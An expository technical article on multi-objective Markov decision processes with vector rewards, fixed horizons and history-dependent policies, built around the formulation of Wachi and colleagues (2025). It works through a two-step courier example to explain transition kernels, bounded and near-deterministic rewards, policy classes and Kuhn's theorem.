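# Multi-objective Markov decision processes with vector rewards and history-dependent policies

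## Background: decisions in episodes scored on several rewards

A multi-objective Markov decision process is a model of a sequence of decisions, each of which yields several rewards. For a delivery robot, these could be separate numbers for parcels moved, collisions and battery use. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which the process stops after a fixed number of steps and the rule that picks the actions may use the whole history of the run so far, including past rewards.

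### One reward per step

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a single reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the textbook account. It separates an agent, which makes the decisions, from an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step t, the agent observes the environment's state s_t and takes an action a_t. The environment then produces a numerical reward r_t and moves to a new state. (Sutton and Barto number that reward t+1; both conventions are common.) The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

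Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

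Many tasks divide into separate runs, called episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. In the setting of Wachi and colleagues, every episode starts in the same state s_1 and lasts exactly H steps, where H is the horizon. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r_1 + … + r_H. In tasks that never end, this sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which shrinks a reward more the further in the future it lies. With a finite horizon and bounded rewards, the sum is always finite, so discounting is unnecessary.

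A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. In the textbook, it assigns a probability to each action in each state and can be deterministic ("always search") or random ("search with probability 0.7"). Wachi and colleagues let those probabilities depend on the context, which is roughly everything that has happened so far in the episode.

The environment, the policy or both may be random, so one policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The expected return J(π) is the average return over all the episodes that π could produce, weighted by their probabilities. With a single reward, J(π) is a single number, so any policy is better than, equal to or worse than any other, and an optimal policy is one with the largest J.

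### From one reward to m

Sutton and Barto write that rewards are "always single numbers". This convention rests on what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. The convention is awkward for the can-collecting robot, because its reward of −3 for a rescue means that one rescue cancels three cans. Somebody had to choose that exchange rate, and two offices might well choose different ones.

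A multi-objective MDP leaves the exchange rate out. The reward at step t becomes a reward vector r_t with m components, one for each reward dimension. For the robot m could be 2, with cans in one component and rescues in the other. The rest carries over component by component:

- The return vector R̂ (read "R-hat") is the sum r_1 + … + r_H of the reward vectors in one episode. It is a random quantity.
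- The value vector of a policy is the expected return vector, J(π) = E^π[R̂] = (J_1(π), …, J_m(π)), where E^π denotes the average over episodes under π.

With m = 1 this is the ordinary MDP again.

If the designer knows in advance what each dimension is worth and can express these values as weights w_1 to w_m, the vector r_t can be replaced by the weighted sum of its components. The expected total of this sum over an episode is exactly w_1 J_1(π) + … + w_m J_m(π), so any method for ordinary MDPs will work. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, the standard survey of 2013, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge this and describe cases in which the replacement fails or is unattractive. The weights may be unknown at planning time, as when a transport system must trade travel time against pollution credits whose market price keeps changing. Sometimes nobody can state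 the weights at all, as when a new train line would speed up commuting but block a beautiful view, and people can't say how many minutes the view is worth. Finally, some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also criticise how engineers usually design a scalar reward, adjusting it by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable. Engineers who do this examine only a few of the possible trade-offs, and they make a choice that belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of how to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of weighing the two aims and found some policies superior to the original ones.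 This evidence comes from one task, and it counts more against choosing a scalar reward carelessly than against scalar rewards as such. A scalar reward is still justified where the weights are known and a weighted sum expresses the preference.

### The courier example

In a small invented example, a courier acts for two steps (H = 2) and goes either slow or fast at each step. The reward vector has three dimensions: delivery, which is desirable, and collisions and energy, where less is better.

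| Action and outcome | Probability | Delivery | Collisions | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fast, no collision | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fast, collision | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The courier starts in a fixed state and then moves to a second state, which is the same regardless of whether it went fast or hit something at step 1. The same two actions are available there with the same probabilities.

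Under the policy "fast, then slow", the fast step ends in a collision in half of the episodes, and the return vector is then (1, 1, 0.6) + (0.4, 0, 0.2) = (1.4, 1, 0.8). In the other half, it is (1.4, 0, 0.8). The value vector is the average of the two, (1.4, 0.5, 0.8). The courier can't observe this vector as the return of any single episode, because each episode has either one collision or none.

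The same calculation works for every policy at once. Let n be the expected number of fast actions in an episode, a number between 0 and 2. It is the probability of going fast at step 1 plus the overall probability of going fast at step 2. A slow action contributes (0.4, 0, 0.2). A fast action contributes (1, 0.5, 0.6) on average, and it does so whatever led the courier to choose it, because the chance of a collision is 1/2 regardless of the past. Expectations add, so

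J(π) = (2 − n) · (0.4, 0, 0.2) + n · (1, 0.5, 0.6) = (0.8 + 0.6n, 0.5n, 0.4 + 0.4n).

Always going slow (n = 0) gives (0.8, 0, 0.4), and always going fast (n = 2) gives (2, 1, 1.2).

Policies with the same n have the same value vector, even when their episodes are quite different. For example, a courier who tosses a fair coin at each step has n = 1, so this policy has the same value vector as "fast, then slow". But total delivery under "fast, then slow" is always 1.4, while the coin-tosser delivers 0.8 in a quarter of episodes, 1.4 in half and 2 in the remaining quarter.

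### Comparing value vectors

Unlike numbers, vectors have no natural total order. The weakest sensible way to compare them is Pareto dominance. If more is better in every dimension, a vector u dominates a vector v when u_i ≥ v_i for every i and u_j > v_j for at least one j. For costs, the inequalities are reversed. A value vector is Pareto-optimal when no policy's value vector dominates it, so no policy can improve it in one dimension without making it worse in another. A Pareto-optimal vector is also called "efficient", "admissible" or "non-dominated".

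No courier policy dominates another with a different n, because raising n increases delivery but also increases collisions and energy use. Suppose the courier also had a third gear that, like going slow, delivered 0.4 and never caused a collision, but used 0.3 units of energy. Using it at both steps would give (0.8, 0, 0.6). Always going slow gives (0.8, 0, 0.4), which dominates that, so someone who cares only about these three quantities has no reason to pick the third gear.

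Dominance removes bad options and then stops, so a choice among the rest needs some further input. One common form of input is a set of limits. The constrained problem singles out the first dimension as the one to maximise and treats all the others as costs, each with its own threshold b_k:

maximise J_1(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ b_k for k = 2, …, m.

Roijers and colleagues stress that setting constraints on objectives is very different from weighing the objectives against each other. A policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however much reward it collects.

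Suppose the courier's thresholds are 0.5 expected collisions and 1 unit of expected energy. The collision limit requires 0.5n ≤ 0.5, so n can be at most 1. The energy limit requires 0.4 + 0.4n ≤ 1, so n can be at most 1.5. Delivery grows with n, so the best choice is n = 1, with value vector (1.4, 0.5, 0.8), and the energy limit has no effect. Tightening the energy limit to 0.6 makes it the binding constraint, which lowers the best n to 0.5 and changes the value vector to (1.1, 0.25, 0.6).

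The thresholds apply to averages. "Fast, then slow" satisfies a limit of 0.5 expected collisions even though every second episode contains a collision. A guarantee for each episode requires a different constraint.

### Where the formulation comes from

Douglas White's early paper *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) extended the Bellman equations to vector rewards. In an ordinary MDP, these equations find the best expected return by working backwards from the last step. Researchers relied on White's extension for four decades. Mifrani's *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension of the Bellman Equations* (2023) then presented a problem with two states and two actions in which White's equations yield value vectors that no policy can reach if it chooses actions using only the current state and step, as White's policies do. One of Mifrani's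 repairs is to let policies remember earlier states.

The survey by Roijers and colleagues gathered what they called a growing but fragmented literature, and the survey's definition is still in use. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a paper on choosing among trained policies, defines the vector reward function, discount factor and Pareto dominance in much the same way. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) defines a fixed-horizon version with H steps and M rewards, and Mifrani and Noll (2025) use another in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*. In both, the policy depends only on the current state and the step number.

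Wachi and colleagues differ on that last point, though Roijers and colleagues had already noted that a policy, in the broadest sense, can condition on everything the agent knows. The 2025 formulation, which appears in an appendix, combines a fixed horizon, m rewards that may be random, and policies that take in the full context. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is about safe reinforcement learning, and its main text has one reward and one safety cost at each step. The aim there is to maximize the expected reward while keeping the expected safety cost at or below a threshold b, which is the constrained problem with m = 2. The appendix replaces the pair with m rewards "as a more general formulation" and carries out the theoretical analysis in that form. The main text's problem is the case where the first dimension is the reward and the second is the safety cost.

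The paper's method learns a policy offline, from a fixed collection of complete recorded episodes. Each record lists the states, actions and reward vectors in order. For the courier, one record might read: first state, fast, (1, 1, 0.6); second state, slow, (0.4, 0, 0.2). The behaviour policy, written β, chose the actions in the records. It could be a human driver or an older controller, and it need not perform well. Wachi and colleagues assume that all the episodes come from the same β and are independent of one another.

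Learning offline is attractive when mistakes are harmful, because the learner takes no actions during training and so cannot take an unsafe one. The risk comes at deployment, when the new policy may face situations that differ from those in the records. The data also cover only what β did. If β always goes slow, no amount of data will show that a fast courier has a collision half the time.

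## The transition kernel: one draw gives the reward vector and the next state

Wachi and colleagues write their process as a tuple (S, A, H, s_1, P_T). S and A are the sets of states and actions, and H and s_1 are the horizon and the fixed initial state, as before. (They note that a random initial state would be an easy extension.) The last entry, the transition kernel P_T, covers everything the environment does, including the rewards:

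P_T : S × A → Δ(ℝ^m × S).

Here Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over a set X, and ℝ^m × S is the set of pairs of a reward vector and a state. So P_T assigns to each state and action one distribution over such pairs. At step t, a single draw (r_t, s_{t+1}) ~ P_T(s_t, a_t) gives both the reward vector and the next state.

For the courier, m = 3. Going slow in the first state gives the pair ((0.4, 0, 0.2), second state) with probability 1. Going fast gives ((1, 0, 0.6), second state) or ((1, 1, 0.6), second state), each with probability 1/2.

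The draw at step H must also give a next state, although no decision follows it. Wachi and colleagues set s_{H+1} = ⊥, a dummy state in which nothing happens. The courier's states in one episode are therefore first, second, and ⊥.

"Kernel" is a term from probability theory. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) defines a Markov kernel from X to Y as a map that gives each point of X a probability distribution over Y, or "more intuitively a random point in Y". The probability of any fixed event in Y must also be a measurable function of the point in X. This condition makes the necessary integrals well defined, and it holds automatically when X is finite.

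### Four ways to write the rewards

Many papers on Markov decision processes describe rewards more simply. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) uses the simplest form, a fixed function r(s, a). The state and action then determine the reward, so total reward varies between episodes only because the states and actions vary. The courier doesn't fit this form because its collisions are random, and a fixed function could only record their average, half a collision every time.

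Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, examine what this averaging loses. One of their examples is a warehouse that holds at most two units. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each unit sells for 8, and demand is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A manager with an empty warehouse who orders two units pays 8 and takes in 0, 8 or 16, so the profit is −8, 0 or 8. A fixed reward function would record the average profit, 0, every time. This keeps the expected profit correct but omits the one-in-four chance of losing 8, which is what matters to a manager who wants to limit the risk of a large loss.

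The warehouse does fit a function R(s, a, s′) that also takes the next state, because the number of units sold can be worked out from the stock left at the end. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector version, C(s, a, s′), for several costs at once. This form works whenever the next state shows how the chance event behind the reward turned out. The courier reaches the same second state with or without a collision, so a modeller would have to split that state into "second state after a collision" and "second state after no collision".

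*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) instead gives the reward its own distribution g_t(r | s, a), separate from the transition probabilities p_t(s′ | s, a). Its rewards are single numbers, but the same model with vector rewards could describe the courier, because the collision is random and the next state is certain. Drawing the reward and next state independently fails when one event determines both. Suppose a collision has probability 1/2 and always sends the courier to a repair shop. With independent draws, an undamaged courier would end up in the shop in a quarter of cases, and a damaged one would continue without repair in another quarter.

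The joint kernel handles all of these cases:

| Form | Reward can vary when s, a and s′ are fixed | Reward can depend on which s′ occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function r(s, a) | no | no |
| Function R(s, a, s′) | no | yes |
| Separate distributions for r and s′ | yes | no |
| Joint kernel P_T(r, s′ \| s, a) | yes | yes |

The joint kernel is equivalent to drawing the next state first and then drawing the reward from a distribution that depends on s, a and s′. Ma and Yu's most general reward type has this form, and the reward function in *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) also takes the next state as an argument.

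Ma and Yu prove that a fixed reward function can replace random rewards if the modeller may redesign the states. Given a finite process with random rewards that depend on the transition, they build a larger process in which each state records the old state, action, new state and reward of one transition. The reward is then a fixed function of the larger process's state, and it arrives one step later than in the original process. For every policy in the original process, they construct a matching policy in the larger one with the same distribution of returns.

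Redesigning the states can therefore replace the joint kernel, but the number of new states grows with |S|² · |A| times the number of possible rewards. Ma and Yu's proof also covers only finite state spaces, which excludes rewards from a continuous range. Because the new state contains the last reward, a policy without memory can react to a reward that could not be inferred from the original state. Keeping the original states and putting the randomness in the kernel is therefore better for comparing policies with and without memory.

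In the main text of their paper, Wachi and colleagues describe the constrained problem by transition probabilities P, a reward function r(s, a) and a safety-cost function g(s, a). Turning these into a kernel with m = 2 takes two moves: draw s′ from P(s, a), then attach the pair (r(s, a), g(s, a)). In symbols, for every set B of states,

P_T({(r(s, a), g(s, a))} × B | s, a) = P(B | s, a).

In this kernel, s and a determine the reward vector, so the main text's model, as written, restricts both the number of rewards and their randomness compared with the general model. If the safety cost is the courier's collisions, g would have to be 0.5 for every fast action. To count collisions in whole numbers, the modeller has to specify P_T directly, even with m = 2.

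### The two-coin test

With several rewards, the kernel also determines how the components of the reward vector vary together. The smallest example has one step, one action and two rewards. Kernel A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability 1/2. Kernel B draws each reward independently as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/4.

Under both kernels, each reward taken alone is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so the mean reward vector is (1/2, 1/2) and separate histograms of the two rewards would look the same. But the reward vector (1, 0) has probability 1/2 under A and 1/4 under B. If the first reward records a delivery and the second a collision, a delivery without a collision is twice as likely under A.

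Because the process has one step, the return vector equals the reward vector. Its distribution therefore differs between A and B, but the value vector is the same. Pareto comparisons and limits on expected costs depend only on value vectors, so they give the same results under both kernels. A limit on the probability of a collision without a delivery could be met under one kernel and violated under the other.

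Return-conditioned policies also depend on the joint distribution. Such a policy starts from the behaviour policy's action probabilities and reweights each action by how likely it is to lead to the target return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the weights from Bayes' rule for a single reward, and the same rule works for vectors. Suppose action a leads to kernel A, action b leads to kernel B, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. For the target (1, 0), the return-conditioned policy picks a with probability

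(1/2 · 1/2) / (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4) = 2/3.

For the target (1, 1), the policy always picks action b, because action a never gives both rewards. Someone who knew only the separate distribution of each reward, and assumed the rewards were independent, would calculate a probability of 1/2 for each action under either target.

In longer episodes, the value vector of a policy that reacts to past rewards can depend on the joint distribution. Suppose a second step offers an extra (1, 0), and a policy accepts only if the first reward vector was (1, 0). Its expected total in the first dimension is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 under A and 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 under B. The set of achievable value vectors is still the same for both kernels. For example, a different policy can achieve an expected total of 1 in the first dimension under B by accepting the offer with probability 1/2, regardless of the first reward vector.

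Distributional reinforcement learning models the whole distribution of the return, not only its mean. Most research in the field has studied a single reward. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) extends the approach to the joint distribution of returns from several reward sources, with the stated aim of capturing how their randomness is correlated. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that having more than one reward dimension creates new computational and statistical difficulties. Size alone is a problem, because a grid with 100 cells per dimension needs 100 numbers for one reward and a million for three.

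### From one step to a whole episode

A policy and a kernel together determine the probability of every possible episode. Let π(a_t | x_t) be the probability that the policy picks a_t in the context x_t. When there are finitely many outcomes, the probability of an episode is the product of the policy's and the kernel's probabilities in the order in which the events occur:

ℙ^π(episode) = π(a_1 | x_1) · P_T(r_1, s_2 | s_1, a_1) · … · π(a_H | x_H) · P_T(r_H, s_{H+1} | s_H, a_H).

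Each policy factor may depend on the whole context, but the kernel factors depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property.

Take a courier who goes fast at step 1, then slow if there was a collision and fast if there wasn't. Three episodes are possible:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability | Return vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, collision | Slow | 1 · 1/2 · 1 · 1 = 1/2 | (1.4, 1, 0.8) |
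| Fast, no collision | Fast, collision | 1 · 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/4 | (2, 1, 1.2) |
| Fast, no collision | Fast, no collision | 1 · 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/4 | (2, 0, 1.2) |

The weighted average is (1.7, 0.75, 1). The expected number of fast actions is n = 1.5, and the formula from the background section gives the same value vector.

Xia and Yu write out the same kind of product, but their history lists only states and actions. This loses no information because their reward is a function of the state and action. With the joint kernel, the list "first state, fast, second state" does not determine whether there was a collision, so the episode must also include the reward vectors.

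When rewards come from a continuous range, any exact reward vector may have probability zero, and integrals replace the products of probabilities. Marion calls the underlying operation the composition-product of two kernels. Given x, it draws y from the first kernel, then z from the second kernel given both x and y, and returns the pair (y, z). Alternating between the policy and P_T in this way, H times each, gives the distribution over episodes. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the same pattern to an optimisation algorithm that picks points and receives noisy measurements of a function. The next point may depend on all earlier points and measurements, while each measurement depends only on the point just chosen.

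This completes the construction for a finite horizon, but not for an infinite one. If the courier goes fast forever, every infinite sequence of collisions and safe steps has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 · … = 0, so the probabilities of single episodes no longer determine the distribution. The product formula still gives a distribution over the first n steps for every n. We still need to check whether there is a distribution over infinite episodes that agrees with all of these.

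By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, exactly one probability distribution over infinite episodes is consistent with the initial state distribution, the policy and the transition kernel. Marion, who has formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean, points out that it places no restrictions on the spaces involved, so states and rewards can be of any kind. The main step of the proof is to show that if a shrinking sequence of events, each about finitely many steps, has probabilities that all stay above some ε > 0, then some infinite episode belongs to every event. The proof constructs this episode one step at a time. If the probabilities stay above ε on average over the first outcome, then at least one first outcome keeps all the conditional probabilities at ε or more. Fixing that outcome and repeating the argument for each later step gives the required episode.

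Feinstein and colleagues use the theorem to define expected discounted costs over an infinite horizon. Xia and Yu also cite it, but their horizon and their sets of states and actions are finite, so the ordinary product is enough, as it is for the courier.

### Bounded rewards and near-determinism

So far P_T can be any kernel. Wachi and colleagues add two assumptions about it for their error bounds on return-conditioned policies.

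The first is that rewards are bounded. Under every policy, each component of each reward vector lies between 0 and 1 with probability 1, so the return vector lies in [0, H]^m. The courier's rewards satisfy this. A reward between −3 and 1 can be made to satisfy it by adding 3 and dividing by 4. With a fixed number of steps, this shifts and scales every return by the same amounts, and any thresholds can be adjusted to match. The assumption rules out unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise.

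The second assumption is that the environment is nearly deterministic. For each state and action there must be a predicted reward vector r̂(s, a) and a predicted next state ŝ′(s, a), with three small constants:

- δ is the tolerated size of ordinary noise in the rewards. A reward vector is in the δ-neighbourhood of the prediction if every component is within δ of its predicted value.
- ε_r limits larger deviations. Outside the δ-neighbourhood, the probability density of the reward vector is at most ε_r everywhere.
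- ε_s limits surprises in the state. The next state equals ŝ′(s, a) with probability at least 1 − ε_s.

This concerns only the environment. The policy may be as random as it likes.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues had used a simpler condition for a single reward, which required both the reward and the next state to exactly equal their predicted values with probability at least 1 − ε. If a battery reading has continuous noise of a thousandth of a unit, the reward almost never equals the prediction, so ε has to be 1. Using a neighbourhood instead of exact equality allows for this noise with δ = 0.001.

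The constants ε_r and ε_s measure different things, because ε_s is a probability and ε_r is a density. A low density can still add up to a high probability over a large region. For instance, a reward distributed uniformly over the interval from 0 to 100 has density 0.01 everywhere in that interval, but it differs from a predicted value of 50 by more than 1 with probability 0.98.

Bounded rewards prevent this. All reward vectors lie in the unit cube [0, 1]^m, and the volume of that cube is 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1 for every m. The probability of a large deviation is the integral of the density over the part of the cube outside the δ-neighbourhood, so

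P_T(some component of r misses its prediction by more than δ | s, a) ≤ ε_r · (volume of that part) ≤ ε_r.

Suppose m = 2, δ = 0.05 and the predicted reward vector is (0.4, 0.2). With probability 0.98 the reward vector is drawn from the neighbourhood, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly from the unit square. The density outside the neighbourhood is 0.02, so ε_r = 0.02. The neighbourhood has area 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the exact probability of a large deviation is 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

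If each reward lay between 0 and 10 instead, the volume would be 10^m and the bound would become 10^m · ε_r, or 1,000 · ε_r for three rewards. Rescaling the rewards to the unit cube doesn't remove the factor, because it multiplies the density by the same 10^m.

Wachi and colleagues use the bound to compare P_T with an idealised kernel, which is P_T conditioned on the reward vector lying in the δ-neighbourhood and the next state being the predicted one. The probabilities of any event under the two kernels differ by at most ε_r + ε_s. This holds even when a reward deviation and an unexpected next state have the same cause, because the probability that at least one of two events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. In the proof, they cite only the near-deterministic assumption, though the last step also needs bounded rewards. The omission is harmless because their theorem on the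 error of return-conditioned policies assumes both.

Wachi and colleagues also describe their assumption as more general than the one in Brandfonbrener and colleagues. It is more general for continuous noise and for several rewards, but stricter for rare accidents with a fixed penalty. If going slow caused a collision once in a thousand times, the older condition, extended to vectors, would hold with ε = 0.001. The newer one would fail for every δ below 1/2, because the single reward vector (0.4, 1, 0.2) would have positive probability and therefore no finite density. Replacing the density bound with a bound on the probability of a large deviation would allow such accidents. But Wachi and colleagues need the density itself at step H, where their proof evaluates it at the exact reward vector that would complete the target return.

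The courier's fast action fails as well. Even with a prediction of half a collision, the neighbourhood contains both of the action's outcomes only if δ is at least 1/2. A tolerance that large covers the entire range of the collision component, so the assumption would no longer restrict collisions.

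## The context: the partial history a policy can condition on

The transition kernel uses only the current state and action, but a policy may use much more. In the setting of Wachi and colleagues, it picks a_t on the basis of the context, which lists everything that has happened in the episode so far:

x_t = (s_1, a_1, r_1, …, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, s_t).

The list ends with the current state because a_t and r_t are still to come. At step 1 it contains only the initial state, so x_1 = s_1. The set of all contexts at step t is X_t = (S × A × ℝ^m)^{t−1} × S, and X is the union of X_1 to X_H. A context-dependent policy is a map

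π : X → Δ(A)

from each context to a probability distribution over actions. The definition of x_t also makes sense for t = H + 1, where it gives the complete episode followed by the dummy state ⊥. X leaves this one out, since no decision remains.

The courier has one context at step 1 and three at step 2:

- (first state, slow, (0.4, 0, 0.2), second state)
- (first state, fast, (1, 0, 0.6), second state)
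- (first state, fast, (1, 1, 0.6), second state)

A courier policy therefore consists of four probabilities of going fast, one for step 1 and one for each of these contexts. The policy "fast, then slow only after a collision" sets the probability to 1 at step 1 and after a fast step without a collision, and to 0 after a collision. The probability after a slow step can take any value, because this courier never starts slowly.

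X_2 also contains contexts that cannot occur, such as a slow step that delivers 7. A policy must assign probabilities in these contexts too, but those probabilities have no effect. Main and Randour (2022) prove in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* that, in a broad class of games that includes Markov decision processes, two strategies produce the same distribution over outcomes exactly when they agree on every history that can arise under one of them.

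The number of contexts grows quickly with the horizon. Suppose the courier works for more than two steps and stays in the second state after step 1. Each step can go three ways (slow, fast without a collision, fast with one), so there are 3^{t−1} contexts at step t and (3^H − 1)/2 over all H steps. The total is 4 for H = 2, 29,524 for H = 10 and about 1.7 billion for H = 20.

If energy use can be any real number in an interval, there are uncountably many contexts by step 2. No table can then list a policy's probabilities, and two recorded episodes will almost never share a context after step 1. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, conclude that a learner has to generalise from the contexts it has met to others. They also cite a result that, in the worst case for their very broad class of problems, the number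 of episodes needed to learn a good policy grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Step numbers and past rewards

A policy on X needs no separate argument for the step number, because x_t contains exactly t states. The current state alone may not reveal the step; in the longer courier problem, the second state looks the same at step 2 and step 9. Some authors therefore build the step into the state. Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs*, divide the states into H + 1 separate layers, with every transition leading from one layer to the next. The two-step courier problem already has this form, and any other finite-horizon problem can be given it by making a copy of each state for each step.

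The context includes past rewards because states and actions may not determine them. For example, the courier's states and actions don't determine whether a collision occurred, so a policy given only those could not slow down after one. Feinstein and colleagues can define the history without rewards, as h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, …, a_{t−1}, s_t) with steps numbered from 0, because their fixed cost function gives every past cost from the states and actions. Past rewards and safety costs are redundant for the same reason in the main text of Wachi and colleagues, but not in the appendix.

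The appendix also requires that, given the past states and actions, the behaviour policy β's action probabilities do not depend on past rewards. For the courier, β may go fast more often after a slow step than after a fast one, but after a fast step its action probabilities must be the same whether or not there was a collision. A human driver who slows down after hitting something violates this assumption, unless the state records the collision. The assumption applies only to β, so the policies learned from its data may still depend on past rewards.

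### Policy classes by the information they use

Most policies in practice ignore a large part of the context. Any summary of the context defines a class of policies, namely those that give the same action probabilities in any two contexts with the same summary. Four such classes are common:

| Policy class | Information used | Courier's inputs for H = 10 | Deterministic version | Randomised version |
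|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | s_t | 2 | S → A | S → Δ(A) |
| Markov | s_t and t | 10 | S × {1, …, H} → A | S × {1, …, H} → Δ(A) |
| Accrued-reward | s_t, t and w_t | 220 | S × {1, …, H} × ℝ^m → A | S × {1, …, H} × ℝ^m → Δ(A) |
| Full-context | x_t | 29,524 | X → A | X → Δ(A) |

The accrued reward w_t = r_1 + … + r_{t−1} is the sum of the reward vectors received so far, with w_1 = 0. Each class contains the ones above it, since a policy can ignore information. But a larger class does not always achieve better value vectors. The next section covers when it does.

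A deterministic courier policy chooses slow or fast for each input, and a randomised policy sets a probability of going fast for each input. With ten steps, there are therefore 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic Markov policies and 2^29,524 deterministic full-context policies.

The accrued reward is a much shorter summary than the full context because it drops the order of events. A slow step and a collision give (1.4, 1, 0.8) in either order. At step t, the courier has only t(t + 1)/2 possible values of w_t, compared with 3^{t−1} contexts. In a two-step problem, w_2 identifies the context completely because only one step comes before it.

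Mannor and Tsitsiklis compare the Markov, accrued-reward and full-history policy classes for a single reward, each with and without randomisation. With m rewards, the accrued reward w_t has m components instead of one.

Papers use different terms for these policies. Main and Randour call a stationary policy "memoryless" and a deterministic one "pure". *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses "Markovian" for policies that depend only on the state, whereas the Markov policies of Feinstein and colleagues may change from step to step. The difference matters when the horizon is finite. In the longer problem, a courier's policy of going fast at step 2 and slow at step 9 is Markov as Feinstein and colleagues use the term, but not as Zhou and colleagues do.

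A policy can also carry a summary of the history, which it updates at each step. *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Roijers, Röpke and colleagues, 2021) studies policies that carry a target value vector. In its example, the initial target is (5, 5), and the first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The new target must be (10, 0) in one state and (0, 10) in the other, which average to (5, 5). Keeping (5, 5) as the target in both states would lead to (4, 4), the closest vector available in each. Since each new target depends on the previous one, a policy can act differently in the same state after different routes to it. The update uses expected rewards, so these policies depend on past states and actions but not on the rewards received. A courier with such a policy would do the same thing after a collision as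 after a fast step without one.

### Randomising at each step or once at the start

A randomised context-dependent policy draws a new action at every step. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy. In a mixed strategy, the agent instead draws a complete deterministic policy before the episode begins and follows it to the end.

Kuhn's theorem states that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets past observations or actions. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that gives every episode the same probability, and vice versa. The return vector therefore has the same distribution under both, so the choice between them does not affect any objective. According to *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025), Kuhn proved the result for games on finite trees and Aumann extended it to infinite games.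 Context-dependent policies satisfy perfect recall because x_t lists every past state, action and reward.

To turn a mixed strategy into a step-by-step policy, Main and Randour give the formula

π(a | x) = P(the drawn policy fits x and picks a in x) / P(the drawn policy fits x).

A deterministic policy fits x if it would have taken every action in x. Suppose the courier draws "always fast" with probability 1/2, "fast, then slow" with probability 1/4 and "always slow" with probability 1/4. At step 1 the equivalent policy goes fast with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A fast first step rules out "always slow", so at step 2 the policy goes fast again with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. After a slow first step it never goes fast.

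All the policies in this draw are Markov, but the equivalent step-by-step policy is not, because its choice at step 2 depends on the action taken at step 1. A Markov policy with the same overall probability of going fast at each step would go fast with probability 3/4 at step 1 and, independently, 1/2 at step 2. It has the same value vector, because n = 1.25 in both cases, but it goes fast twice in 3/8 of episodes instead of 1/2.

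This is why the theorem requires players to observe their own actions. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) points out that without this condition there are mixed strategies that no behavioural strategy can imitate. A courier whose record contained only the states could not reproduce the draw above one step at a time.

The conversion in the other direction draws independent numbers u_1, …, u_H uniformly between 0 and 1 before the episode. At step t, the policy goes fast if u_t is below π(fast | x_t), so it is deterministic once the numbers are fixed. Mannor and Tsitsiklis define randomised policies using random numbers of this kind. The method also works for real-valued rewards, although the draw may then be over infinitely many deterministic policies.

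Kuhn's theorem fails when memory is finite. Main and Randour represent a finite-memory strategy as a Mealy machine, an automaton with a finite set of memory states. At each step the machine picks an action based on its memory state and the state of the process, and then updates its memory. A machine that randomises its actions corresponds to a behavioural strategy, and one that randomises only its starting memory state corresponds to a mixed strategy. Main and Randour prove that machines with random actions can reproduce the behaviour of any machine with a random starting state, but that the reverse does not hold.

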